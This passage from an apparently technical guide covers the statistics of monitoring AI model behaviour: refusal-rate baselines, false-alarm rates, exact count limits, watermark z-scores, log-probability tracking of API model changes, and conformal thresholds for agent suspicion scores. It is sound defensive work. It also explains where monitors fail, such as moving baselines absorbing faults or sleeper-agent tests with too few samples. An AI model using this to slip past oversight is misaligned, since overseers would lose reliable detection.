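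A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real change in behaviour. If security requests fall to 5% of traffic while the refusal rate for general requests rises from 1.0% to 1.5%, the overall rate stays at about 2.0%. An alert on the overall rate does not fire, even though the model refuses general requests 50% more often.

One remedy is to weight today's rates by the old mix. In the table's example, 90% of 1% plus 10% of 11% is 2.0%, so the apparent rise disappears. This keeps a single score and a single alert, but a change in a rare type of request has little effect on the score. If refusals of security requests fell from 11% to 6%, the weighted rate would fall by only 0.5 points, giving a z-score of −1.

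### Separate baselines for different conditions

The alternative is a *conditional baseline*, which has a separate mean and standard deviation for each type of request. Jones-Farmer and colleagues similarly advise sampling and monitoring each machine's output separately when several machines do the same job. With 1,000 security requests a day, the standard error of their refusal rate is 0.99 percentage points, so a fall from 11% to 6% is about five standard errors. Real differences between days would reduce that z-score, but the change would still be far easier to detect than in the weighted rate.

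Language and time of day can affect the baseline, just as the type of task can. A chatbot may refuse more often in one language than in another, and office workers may send different requests from people writing at 3 a.m. The operator can compare Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings, and each language with earlier data in the same language.

Splitting traffic into more groups leaves fewer responses for each baseline. With k equal groups, the standard error in each is √k times as large as for the undivided traffic. If the 1,000 security requests are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has 100 a day and a standard error of 3.1 points, so its refusal rate has to rise from 11% to more than 20% to pass a threshold of 3. Five types of task, ten languages and 24 hours make 1,200 groups, which would average about eight requests each from 10,000 a day. A separate baseline for Mondays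 also has less history to draw on, because only eight of the 56 days in eight weeks of data are Mondays. Each group needs enough reference cases to support a threshold, and each adds another chance of a false alarm.

It therefore makes sense to separate only the conditions under which the score differs substantially. Where data are scarce, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest grouping requests with similar meanings, and note that this treats all requests in a group as equivalent. A group that combines questions about passwords with questions about malware would still be vulnerable to changes in the proportion of each.

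The conditions should describe the request, not the model's response. If a faulty update makes users repeat themselves, conversations become longer, and a baseline that compares long conversations only with other long ones may hide the fault. Conditional baselines also hide changes in the mix of request types, even though a sudden doubling of security requests may deserve a review. The operator can monitor each type's share of requests as a separate score.

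### A fixed and a moving baseline in simulation

Helm and colleagues tested a fixed and a moving baseline on the same drifting behaviour, in a simulation where five agents learned from one another. To get one number per time step, they converted the agents' answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the distances between them for every pair of agents and time steps. They used these distances to place the whole group on a single scale, where similar states lie close together. They monitored the group's position on that scale, with limits at μ ± kσ, and marked the bands for k = 2 and k = 3.

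The fixed baseline produced the repeated false alarms described earlier. For the moving baseline, Helm and colleagues recalculated μ and σ at every step from the previous 200 steps. The limits followed the drift, and the group's position mostly stayed within them. The researchers conclude that a moving baseline is necessary to keep false alarms at a reasonable level when agents learn from a changing environment.

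This evidence comes from a simple simulation in which all the agents ran on one small model and answered short factual questions. Helm and colleagues also calculated the scale from all time steps together, so the number for step 400 depended partly on later steps. A live monitor would have to fix the scale in advance, which could affect its performance.

A moving baseline raises few false alarms because it treats recent behaviour as normal, even when that behaviour is faulty. Suppose a fault raises the daily refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.5% and nobody repairs it. With a 30-day window and an initial standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, a typical z is 3.0 on the first day. After five faulty days have entered the window, its mean and standard deviation have both risen, and z is 1.7. After 15 days z is 0.8, and after 30 days it is zero. The operator can slow this process by excluding days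 that raised an alert from the window until someone has explained them. A moving baseline also absorbs gradual change.

Helm and colleagues prove that, after a shift that changes only the mean, the alarm probability returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the window contains only data from after the shift. The proof assumes independent observations, which they acknowledge their simulation does not produce. They add that cumulative charts, which combine evidence over many checks, have the same limitation if they take their reference from recent data.

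Helm and colleagues conjecture from these results that no monitor can both avoid extra false alarms when agents adapt to real changes and detect harmful drift caused by every possible adversary. They have not proved this for monitors in general. A monitor that also checked whether the agents' answers were correct might distinguish learning from harmful drift more often than one that tracks only how much the answers have changed. The researchers expect the trade-off to persist even with richer information, such as the agents' internal activity, but call this an open question.

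### Using both baselines

An operator can run a frozen and a moving baseline side by side, and the combination of alerts helps to narrow down the cause.

| Frozen baseline | Moving baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Alert | A recent, sudden change |
| Alert | No alert | An older or slower change that the window has absorbed |
| No alert | Alert | A sudden move within the range of the approved version |
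| No alert | No alert | No change large enough for either to detect |

The third row can also indicate a fault. If refusals have settled at 3.3% for good reasons and an update suddenly cuts them to 1.7%, z is −3.2 against the moving baseline but only −0.6 against the frozen one.

Running both baselines adds little work, since both z-scores use the same data, and at the same threshold the two together give at most twice as many false alarms as one baseline whose limits are accurate. A larger problem is that the frozen baseline keeps raising alerts after the operator has accepted a change. With an accepted average of 3.3%, about a third of ordinary days exceed the frozen threshold of 3.5%, and reviewers will soon ignore those alerts. It is better to use the moving baseline for daily alerts and to review the distance from the frozen one at fixed intervals, such as monthly, and before each release.

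Helm and colleagues did not test this pair of baselines, although they say that monitoring such systems requires more than a single chart. Using both baselines shows that behaviour has moved far from the approved version, but it does not remove the trade-off they describe. A person still has to read the responses and decide whether the change is acceptable.

### When to rebuild the baseline

A baseline needs rebuilding when normal behaviour has changed for a known reason and the change is meant to last. The reason might be a new model version, revised instructions, a new grader or the chatbot's launch in another country. Advantive's *Quality Advisor*, a guide from a vendor of quality-control software, warns against recalculating limits every time a process changes and recommends applying the old limits to the new data first. For the chatbot, this would show whether an update affected the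 refusal rate. If the new values still lie within the old limits and around the old mean, the baseline does not need replacing.

A large number of alerts is not a sufficient reason to rebuild the baseline. If refusals have risen to 3.5% because of a fault, rebuilding the baseline stops the alerts but leaves the fault in place. Before approving a new baseline, the operator should know the cause of the change, read a sample of the responses behind it, and wait until the score has settled. The new reference data then need the same Phase I cleaning as the old.

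The team that released the update or has to review the alerts should not be the only one to approve the new baseline, since a more lenient baseline would make its job easier. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that decisions about thresholds and intervention require data scientists, engineers, domain experts and system owners to work together. For a refusal monitor, an engineer would confirm that the data are sound, and someone responsible for safety would confirm that the new behaviour is acceptable. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production.

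The old baseline remains useful after it is replaced. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose comparing current behaviour with both the previous and the original distribution, which requires keeping the original. Someone investigating an old alert also needs the baseline that was in force at the time. The mean and standard deviation alone are not enough, because a later grader may score the same responses differently. The operator should keep the prompts and responses, where privacy rules allow, along with the model and grader versions, the dates, and the reason for removing any case.

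## Why the normal curve can misstate the false-alarm rate

Even with a clean and current baseline, a threshold's false-alarm rate can differ from the expected one. The rates quoted so far, such as 0.27% for a two-sided threshold of 3, assume that the metric is normally distributed and that the operator knows its mean and standard deviation exactly. When these assumptions fail, the actual rate is often several times the quoted one. It can also be lower, in which case the alert misses changes it should detect.

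### Baselines with few values

Suppose the chatbot is new and the operator has only ten daily refusal rates. Even if daily rates follow the normal curve exactly, a new ordinary day will lie more than three estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean about 1.9% of the time, seven times the nominal rate of 0.27%. The rate is higher because the estimated mean is slightly wrong and the estimated standard deviation is often too small, which makes ordinary days look extreme.

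For a baseline of n normally distributed values, z/√(1 + 1/n) follows *Student's t distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This curve resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, especially when n is small. Operators can use it to calculate a *t limit*, a higher threshold that restores the nominal rate.

| Values in the baseline | Two-sided false-alarm rate at a threshold of 3 | Threshold that gives 0.27% |
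|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 0.62% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.36% | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.27% | 3.0 |

These rates are averages over all the baselines an operator might have collected, but the operator has only one, and its errors affect the z-score of every new day. In about 12% of ten-day baselines, the estimated standard deviation is less than 70% of the true one. A threshold of 3 is then at most 2.1 true standard deviations, so even with a correct mean at least 3.6% of normal days raise an alert. A t limit corrects the average rate, but an operator whose baseline greatly underestimates the standard deviation still gets too many false alarms until more data arrive.

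### Values tested against themselves

Some monitoring scripts compute the mean and standard deviation of a whole batch of values, then flag any value in the batch with a high z-score. An extreme value then inflates the standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score.

The effect is greatest when all the other values are identical. If one of n values exceeds the rest by d, it lies d(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is d/√n. Its z-score is therefore (n − 1)/√n, however large d is. The website Statistics By Jim gives this as the maximum z-score in any sample of n values. For ten values the maximum is 2.85, so none of them can trigger an alert at a threshold of 3. An alert is possible only in a batch of at least 11 values.

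Suppose nine daily refusal rates are 1.4%, 1.7%, 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.3% and 2.6%, and the tenth is 6.0%. The tenth day's z-score is 2.75 if the mean and standard deviation are calculated from all ten days, but 11.3 if they are calculated from the first nine.

Leaving the tested value out of the baseline solves the problem for a single extreme value, but two extreme values can still hide each other, which statisticians call *masking*. If two of ten days have the same large rise and the other eight are identical, each of the two has a z of only 2.67 when the operator leaves it out, because the other is still in the baseline.

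Statistical tests for outliers within a sample are more useful for cleaning reference data than for daily alerts. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a test for exactly one outlier in roughly normal data and recommends other methods if there may be more. One of these is the generalised extreme studentised deviate test. According to NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, it can detect one or more outliers, whereas Grubbs' test and another common test can mislead if the analyst assumes the wrong number of outliers.

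### Median-based z-scores

Masking has less effect on a z-score that uses medians:

modified z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their median. On a normal curve, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so MAD/0.6745 estimates the standard deviation. The modified z-score is a value's difference from the median divided by this estimate. For the ten refusal rates above, the median is 2.05% and the MAD is 0.25 points, so the last day has a modified z-score of 10.7, even with that day included in the calculation. A common threshold for this score is 3.5.

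The median absolute deviation (MAD) doesn't depend on how far away the extreme values are, so they can't distort it, but this also discards information. On normal data, estimating the spread equally well takes about 2.7 times as many values with the MAD as with the ordinary standard deviation, so the MAD is a poor choice for short, clean baselines. If more than half of the baseline values are identical, the MAD is zero and the z-score can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the MAD. This is common with daily counts of rare events, since most days have none.

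### Rare events

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one response out of 10,000, or once a day on average. If the events are independent, the daily count follows the *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The mean here is 1, so the standard deviation is also 1, and a z above 3 requires at least five events. The probability of five or more is 0.37%, compared with 0.135% under the normal curve. If the rule also raised alerts at a z of exactly 3, it would include days with four events, and the false-alarm rate would be 1.9%.

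Calculating the probabilities directly from the Poisson distribution fixes this. The table compares the lowest count that passes a z of 3 with the lowest count whose exact false-alarm rate is no more than 0.135%.

| Expected count | Lowest count with z above 3 | False-alarm rate | Exact limit | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 | 8.6% | 3 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.37% | 6 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.55% | 14 | 0.07% |
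| 25 | 41 | 0.20% | 42 | 0.12% |

The worst errors occur when the expected count is far below 1. With 0.09 expected events a day, a single event has a z of 3.03, so the alert fires on 8.6% of normal days. Most exact limits give a false-alarm rate well below 0.135%, because counts are whole numbers and lowering the limit by one would raise the rate above 0.135%.

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, notes that the normal approximation works best when the expected count is at least 4 to 6, so traditional charts for counts perform better as quality gets worse. Even this guideline is too lenient for a threshold of 3, because the false-alarm rate at an expected count of 5 is four times the nominal rate. Operators most need exact limits for the rarest behaviours, which are often the most serious.

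When the number of responses is fixed and the behaviour is not very rare, the *binomial distribution* replaces the Poisson. In the earlier example with 100 security requests a day in one language and a refusal rate of 11%, a z above 3 requires at least 21 refusals. The exact probability of that is 0.26%, about twice the nominal rate. Raising the limit to 22 refusals lowers it to 0.11%.

Low counts also make it impossible to detect a fall. If a model normally reports a certain kind of error five times a day and then stops, z is only −2.2. A count of zero has a z below −3 only if the expected count exceeds 9, so the operator may need to add up several days' counts.

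Exact limits do not allow for related responses or for real differences between days, so either can still raise the false-alarm rate.

### Skewed scores

Scores for single responses are often skewed. For example, most responses may have toxicity ratings near zero, while a few have much higher ones. The exponential curve is a convenient model of such scores because it is highest at zero and falls steadily. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so a one-sided z-score threshold of 3 lies at four times the mean. A value exceeds that threshold with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.83%, which is nearly 14 times the 0.135% expected under a normal curve.

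SigmaXL, a vendor of statistical software, reports the same result as an average of 54.6 checks between false alarms, compared with 370.4 for a two-sided threshold of 3 on normal data. Averaging reduces the skew, but slowly, and averages of four values still give only 96.75 checks between false alarms. SigmaXL cites Schilling and Nelson's calculation that each average would need 166 values for the chart to be robust to skew this severe. With averages of 1,000 exponential ratings, the one-sided false-alarm rate is about 0.17%. An alert on the average toxicity of 1,000 independent responses is therefore fairly safe from this problem, unlike an alert on each response.

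Another remedy is to transform the scores so that they follow the normal curve more closely, and then compute the z-score from the transformed values. For exponential scores, taking the cube root lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.15%. Taking the logarithm overcorrects. It puts the upper threshold at 26 times the original mean, so high scores almost never trigger an alert, while a two-sided rule raises false alarms on the lowest 1.2% of scores. Logarithms are also undefined for ratings of zero. An operator has to choose the transformation by looking at the upper tail of the baseline scores, because a histogram can look roughly normal in the middle but not near the threshold.

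Median-based z-scores do not solve this problem. The MAD reflects the closely packed middle of the distribution, so it understates how far the long tail normally extends. If scores follow an exponential distribution, 4.1% of them have a modified z above the common threshold of 3.5, more than twice the share with an ordinary z above 3.

### Heavy tails and the worst case

A symmetric distribution can also produce too many false alarms if extreme values are more common than the normal curve predicts. Suppose 95% of values come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% come from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The overall standard deviation is 2.44, and 2.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. These extreme values are part of the model's ordinary behaviour, so they have to stay in the baseline.

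One suggested remedy is to smooth the scores with an exponentially weighted moving average, which blends each new value with the earlier ones. Borror, Montgomery and Runger found that this can keep the average interval between false alarms close to its value for normally distributed data, even when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed. *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations* (Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti, 2011) tested the same three chart designs more severely, with 16 distributions and 200,000 simulated runs for each case. When each new value had a weight of 5%, the average interval stayed near the intended 370 checks for most distributions, but fell to 281 when one value in 20 came from a curve five times as wide. With weights of 10% and 20%, false alarms became more frequent for all the heavy-tailed and strongly skewed distributions tested.

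Human and colleagues also found the opposite error. For a distribution with two equal peaks, the smoothed chart with a weight of 5% averaged 5,042 checks between false alarms. They consider such a long interval of no practical use, and warn that fewer false alarms can mean slower detection of real changes. A ceiling on scores causes a similar problem. If helpfulness ratings average 4.5 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, no single rating can have a z-score above 1.7, so an alert for high ratings with a one-sided threshold of 3 would never fire.

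Under Chebyshev's theorem, which Shewhart cited, at most 1/k² of the values in a distribution of any shape can lie k or more standard deviations from the mean. For a threshold of 3, that is 11.1%. A distribution reaches this limit if eight-ninths of its values equal the mean and the rest are split evenly between the points three standard deviations above and below it. Real scores rarely look like that, and the limit for distributions with a single peak is 4.9%.

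Chebyshev's theorem is too conservative for setting thresholds. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27% whatever the shape of the distribution, the threshold would have to be 19.2 standard deviations. With a mean of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chatbot's refusal rate would have to reach 11.6% to trigger an alert. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. Thresholds taken from the ranked baseline scores also avoid assuming a shape, and they don't have to be so extreme.

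### Repeated items counted as independent

Treating repeated items as separate evidence makes the z-score's divisor too small. Wang and Li (2026) measured this effect on real text in *ByteMark*. They study how to detect text watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let a detector recognise a model's writing. The false-alarm problem is the same as in behaviour monitoring, because their detector also raises an alert when a z-score passes a threshold, with human-written text as the normal cases.

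ByteMark uses a secret key to assign a number between 0 and 1 to each byte, the unit in which computers store text. The number looks random and depends on that byte and up to eight bytes before it. A watermarking model favours words whose bytes have high numbers. In human text the numbers should average 1/2, and each has a variance of 1/12. If ū is the average of m independent numbers, the z-score is √(12m) × (ū − 1/2).

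When a phrase recurs, its bytes receive the same numbers again. Wang and Li show that if the detector counts every repeat, the variance of the z-score is ΣAᵢ²/N instead of 1, where Aᵢ is the number of times the i-th distinct item appears and N is the total number of items. If every item appears twice, the design effect from these exact copies doubles the variance to 2.

The z-scores were checked on human text from five collections, using five keys. Counting repeats made little difference on the three English collections. Repeats were much more common in the Chinese collection, which had 1,500 passages of at most 400 characters, and the standard deviation of its z-scores rose to 1.33.

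| Threshold | Nominal rate | Chinese text, repeats counted | Chinese text, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.48% | 0% |

The error grows with the threshold. The observed false-alarm rate was about twice the nominal rate at a threshold of 2, about ten times at 3 and 150 times at 4. Dividing every z-score by 1.33 would not fully correct this, because a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.33 has only 0.13% of its values above 4, compared with the 0.48% observed. The likely reason is that some passages contain far more repetition than others, so their z-scores vary much more. Removing the repeats brought the standard deviation down to 0.98. German text had the same problem to a lesser degree, with a rate of 4.0% at a threshold of 2. If Wang and Li had checked the detector only on English, it would have seemed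 accurate, yet it would have wrongly flagged Chinese writers more than twice as often as intended.

Chatbots also repeat themselves, for example with stock refusals, and users often resend a request that failed. Deleting duplicates is not always right for a behaviour monitor, because the same wrong refusal sent to ten users harms ten people. The operator should then count all ten in the refusal rate and increase the z-score's divisor to allow for the dependence between them.

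### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 12 standard deviations to monitor commercial models from outside. An API is the interface through which a customer's software uses a provider's model. Customers expect an endpoint (one provider's offering of a particular model) to keep serving the same model, but they have no direct way to check.

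The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word). Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These are the natural logarithms of the model's probabilities, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69. The values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of the rounding effects described earlier, so a single difference does not prove the model has changed.

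To compare two sets of responses, Chauvin and colleagues average each token's log probability within each set. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages:

S = (1/k) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here k is the number of different tokens that appear in either set, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

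S cannot be negative, so it does not follow a normal curve around zero. The researchers therefore use a *permutation test*. They pool the responses, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and recompute S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also avoids the normal curve when comparing longer responses, either by shuffling or by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference model.

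Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how well the method detects known changes. It makes 58 altered versions of a model using four kinds of change: further training on 1 to 512 examples, a less compute-intensive form of training called LoRA, removal of some of the model's weights, and random noise added to the weights. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, and each altered version with its original 1,000 times. Each comparison used ten responses per prompt from each side.

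The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison of the original model with an altered one gives a higher test statistic than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
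| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking has a clearer advantage over the algebra questions in cost than in average accuracy. It was much better at detecting the smallest changes, including a single step of ordinary training, although every method performed poorly on LoRA. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a reader cannot work out from a value of 0.915 how many false alarms a chosen threshold will raise in service.

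### Thirty-seven suspected changes

In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour they computed S between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. An alert required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, with the mean and standard deviation both calculated over 100 values. The 1.0 minimum excludes shifts too small to matter. An average shift of 1.0 in log probability means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

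The endpoints had a combined tracking time of 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A one-sided threshold of 3 would give about 500 false alarms on that many checks, even if S were normal with a known mean and standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of about 4.6 would reduce that number to one.

The real data do not meet these assumptions. Each window shares 23 of its 24 responses with the window an hour earlier, so successive values of S are closely related and any false alarms would tend to cluster. The 100 values behind a running standard deviation draw on about 147 hours of responses, enough for only three pairs of windows that do not overlap, so the estimate can be far too small during a quiet week. A very high threshold is therefore sensible, but nobody can work out the false-alarm rate from a threshold of 12. The normal curve puts the rate at practically zero,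 while the one-sided form of Chebyshev's theorem allows up to 0.69%, or about 2,600 of the 375,000 checks.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. The researchers had no record of when the models changed. They asked some providers about the earlier cases, but xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

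Without this ground truth, it is unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed. The study found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI, but the models may have been stable or the changes may have been too small to detect. Many of the subtle changes in TinyChange would probably not raise S above 1.0, so the benchmark's AUROC is a poor guide to the field rule's detection rate. A real change may also be unimportant. In one alert at the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens.

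In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tracked prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that even a slight change in the model can favour one of them. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two other changes may be related to another entry in the same log, but the remaining five have no such support.

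Even a confirmed difference in behaviour does not identify its cause. *AgentProv* (2026) tested how often methods for detecting a substituted model wrongly flag providers that serve the right model but add their own system prompt. Model Equality Testing did so in 67% of cases, another text-based test in 53%, and AgentProv's own method, which compares the model's choices of software tools, in 7%. These are false alarms only if the goal is to detect a swapped model. If a customer wants to know whether the endpoint's behaviour has changed, an alert caused by a new system prompt is correct.

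## Setting the threshold from baseline data

An operator with enough baseline data can set the threshold directly from the observed scores, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. If the alert should fire on 1% of ordinary responses, the threshold is a score that about 1% of the baseline responses exceed.

### Ranking a reference sample

The operator scores m normal alarm units that played no part in building the score, and ranks the results. These units are the *reference sample*. Each new unit then gets a *conformal p-value*:

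p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

The name comes from conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study its use for detecting outliers in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. They treat low scores as suspicious, so they count the reference scores at least as low as the one being tested.

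Suppose the reference sample is 999 normal responses, and a new response has a toxicity rating of 0.62. If four reference responses are rated 0.62 or higher, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An operator who raises an alert whenever p is at most 1% would flag this response. This rule flags every response that scores above the tenth-highest reference score, so the operator can calculate that threshold once and reuse it.

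If the new response is normal, it is one of 1,000 normal responses and is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the m + 1 normal scores is equally likely. The assumption holds for independent draws from one distribution but usually fails when the scores come from different model versions.

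Using the same data to build the score and to set the threshold also breaks exchangeability. In the sleeper-agent test, the score was a response's distance from the average of the safe responses. Each response included in the average pulls it towards itself, so these responses are closer to it than fresh ones, and a threshold based on them would be too low. The reference sample needs the same cleaning as any other baseline.

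The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score unrelated to the unwanted behaviour would still flag 1% of normal responses, and only 1% of bad ones.

### The average rate and the rate for one sample

With 99 reference units and an alert only above their maximum, the false-alarm rate is 1% on average over all the reference samples the operator might have drawn, but the rate for a particular sample can be much higher. The false-alarm rate that a t limit gives is also an average over possible reference samples.

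If the threshold is the highest of 99 reference scores, the false-alarm rate averages 1%, but the true rate depends on which scores were sampled. It exceeds x only if all 99 scores fall below the level that a share x of normal units exceed. The probability of this is (1 − x)⁹⁹, which is 37% for x = 1% and 5% for x = 3%. So about one time in twenty, the true false-alarm rate is more than three times the average.

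Larger samples reduce this variation, but slowly when the intended rate is low. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(mα), where m is the number of reference units and α is the intended rate. Even with 1,600 reference units and an intended rate of 1%, the true rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate in a sample of normal cases at or below 5%. They generated 1,000 data sets with about 500 normal cases each. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

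Their remedy is to use a higher-ranked score as the threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m reference scores, the true false-alarm rate exceeds α only when fewer than r of those scores fall in the top share α of the normal distribution. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, and the operator picks the largest r that keeps it at or below δ, the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. With δ = 5%, the false-alarm rate is at most α with 95% confidence. The table compares the two kinds of guarantee for a rate of 1%.

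| Reference units | Threshold for 1% on average | Threshold for at most 1% with 95% confidence | Average rate with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | None possible | – |
| 299 | 3rd highest | Highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 5th highest | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 84th highest | 0.84% |

The extra confidence requires a higher threshold, which misses more bad cases. Bates and colleagues measured this effect with a rule that limits the share of alerts that are false, rather than the false-alarm rate, to 20%. When they required the limit to hold with 90% confidence instead of on average, the detection rate fell from 68% to 61% for credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% on a data set of digits.

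The operator must also choose the rank before looking at the scores. An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the most convenient one needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 reference units and 90% confidence, one such bound raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%, and the lowest possible p-value from 0.1% to about 0.46%.

### The minimum number of normal units

The highest reference score is the strictest threshold a ranked sample can provide. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if this score cannot guarantee the intended false-alarm rate, no lower score can. The sample must therefore be large enough for its highest score to guarantee that rate.

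With the maximum as the threshold, the true rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ᵐ at most. For this to be no more than δ, m must satisfy

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses because log(1 − α) is negative. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula in an audit of alarms based on models' internal activity.

| False-alarm rate, with 95% confidence | Independent normal units needed |
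|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.135% (the nominal one-sided rate at a z of 3) | 2,218 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For false-alarm rates below about 5%, the minimum number of units is close to 3/α. The 20 safe responses in the sleeper-agent test were too few to guarantee a rate of even 10%. An operator with too few units can collect more, accept a higher rate, or make an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Even with enough units, the alert may rarely detect the unwanted behaviour, because the formula doesn't use the scores of bad cases.

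### Ties and repeated runs

Many scores take only a few values, so many normal units get the same score. Suppose a grader rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, and 30 of 999 normal responses receive a 5. A new response with a 5 has a p-value of at least 31/1,000, or 3.1%, so a rule that alerts only when the p-value is 1% or lower never fires. Alerting on every 5 would give a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and no other threshold on this scale gives a rate close to 1%.

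The formula counts ties against the new unit, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the intended one. This is equivalent to alerting only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, note that breaking ties at random brings the rate closer to the intended one. Two identical responses could then be treated differently, which would be hard to explain to a reviewer. A finer score, such as the average of several graders' ratings, avoids most ties.

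Repeated runs of the same task do not count as independent samples. Suppose the operator runs 30 tasks ten times each and uses the maximum of the 300 scores as the threshold. If the runs were independent, the average false-alarm rate would be 1/301, or 0.33%. But if all ten runs of a task receive the same score, the sample contains only 30 independent scores, and the average false-alarm rate on new tasks is 1/31, or 3.2%.

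The operator can keep one randomly chosen run per task. If a single review covers all ten runs of a task, the operator can instead use the highest of the ten scores as the task's score, as long as tasks in deployment also have ten runs. The confidence guarantee requires independent units, because exchangeability alone supports only the average guarantee.

### Groups with different means and spreads

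Within a single group, ranking z-scores gives the same alerts as ranking raw scores, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation does not change the order. Z-scores help when the reference sample combines groups whose typical scores differ.

Suppose a monitor gives each run of an AI agent a suspicion score. Normal coding runs average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and normal research runs average 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The two groups are the same size, and scores within each are normally distributed. A single threshold for both groups would have to be about 50.5 to give an overall false-alarm rate of 1%. All the false alarms would come from research runs, 2% of which would trigger an alert. A coding run that scores 20 would not trigger one, even though it is five standard deviations above the coding average.

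If the operator converts each score to a z-score using its own group's mean and standard deviation, then ranks all the z-scores together, the threshold is about 2.33. This corresponds to raw scores of 14.7 for coding and 53.3 for research, and each group has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The means and standard deviations have to come from data outside the reference sample.

Because the threshold comes from ranks, the z-scores do not need to follow a normal curve, but the method assumes that their upper tails are similar in every group. If research runs have a heavier tail, they will again raise more than their share of false alarms, even though the overall rate is correct.

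Separate thresholds for each group remove this assumption, but every group then needs its own minimum sample. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, ten groups need 2,990 independent normal units instead of 299. The operator also has to assign new runs to groups the same way as the reference runs, and normal runs within a group have to be exchangeable. The 95% confidence applies to each group separately, so with 20 groups, one may well have a true false-alarm rate above 1%.

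### Fitted tails for very low rates

The operator of a service that handles 100,000 responses a day may want a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or ten a day. To guarantee this rate with 95% confidence by ranking reference scores, the operator would need nearly 30,000 independent normal units. With fewer, the operator can fit a curve to the highest reference scores and extend it beyond the data.

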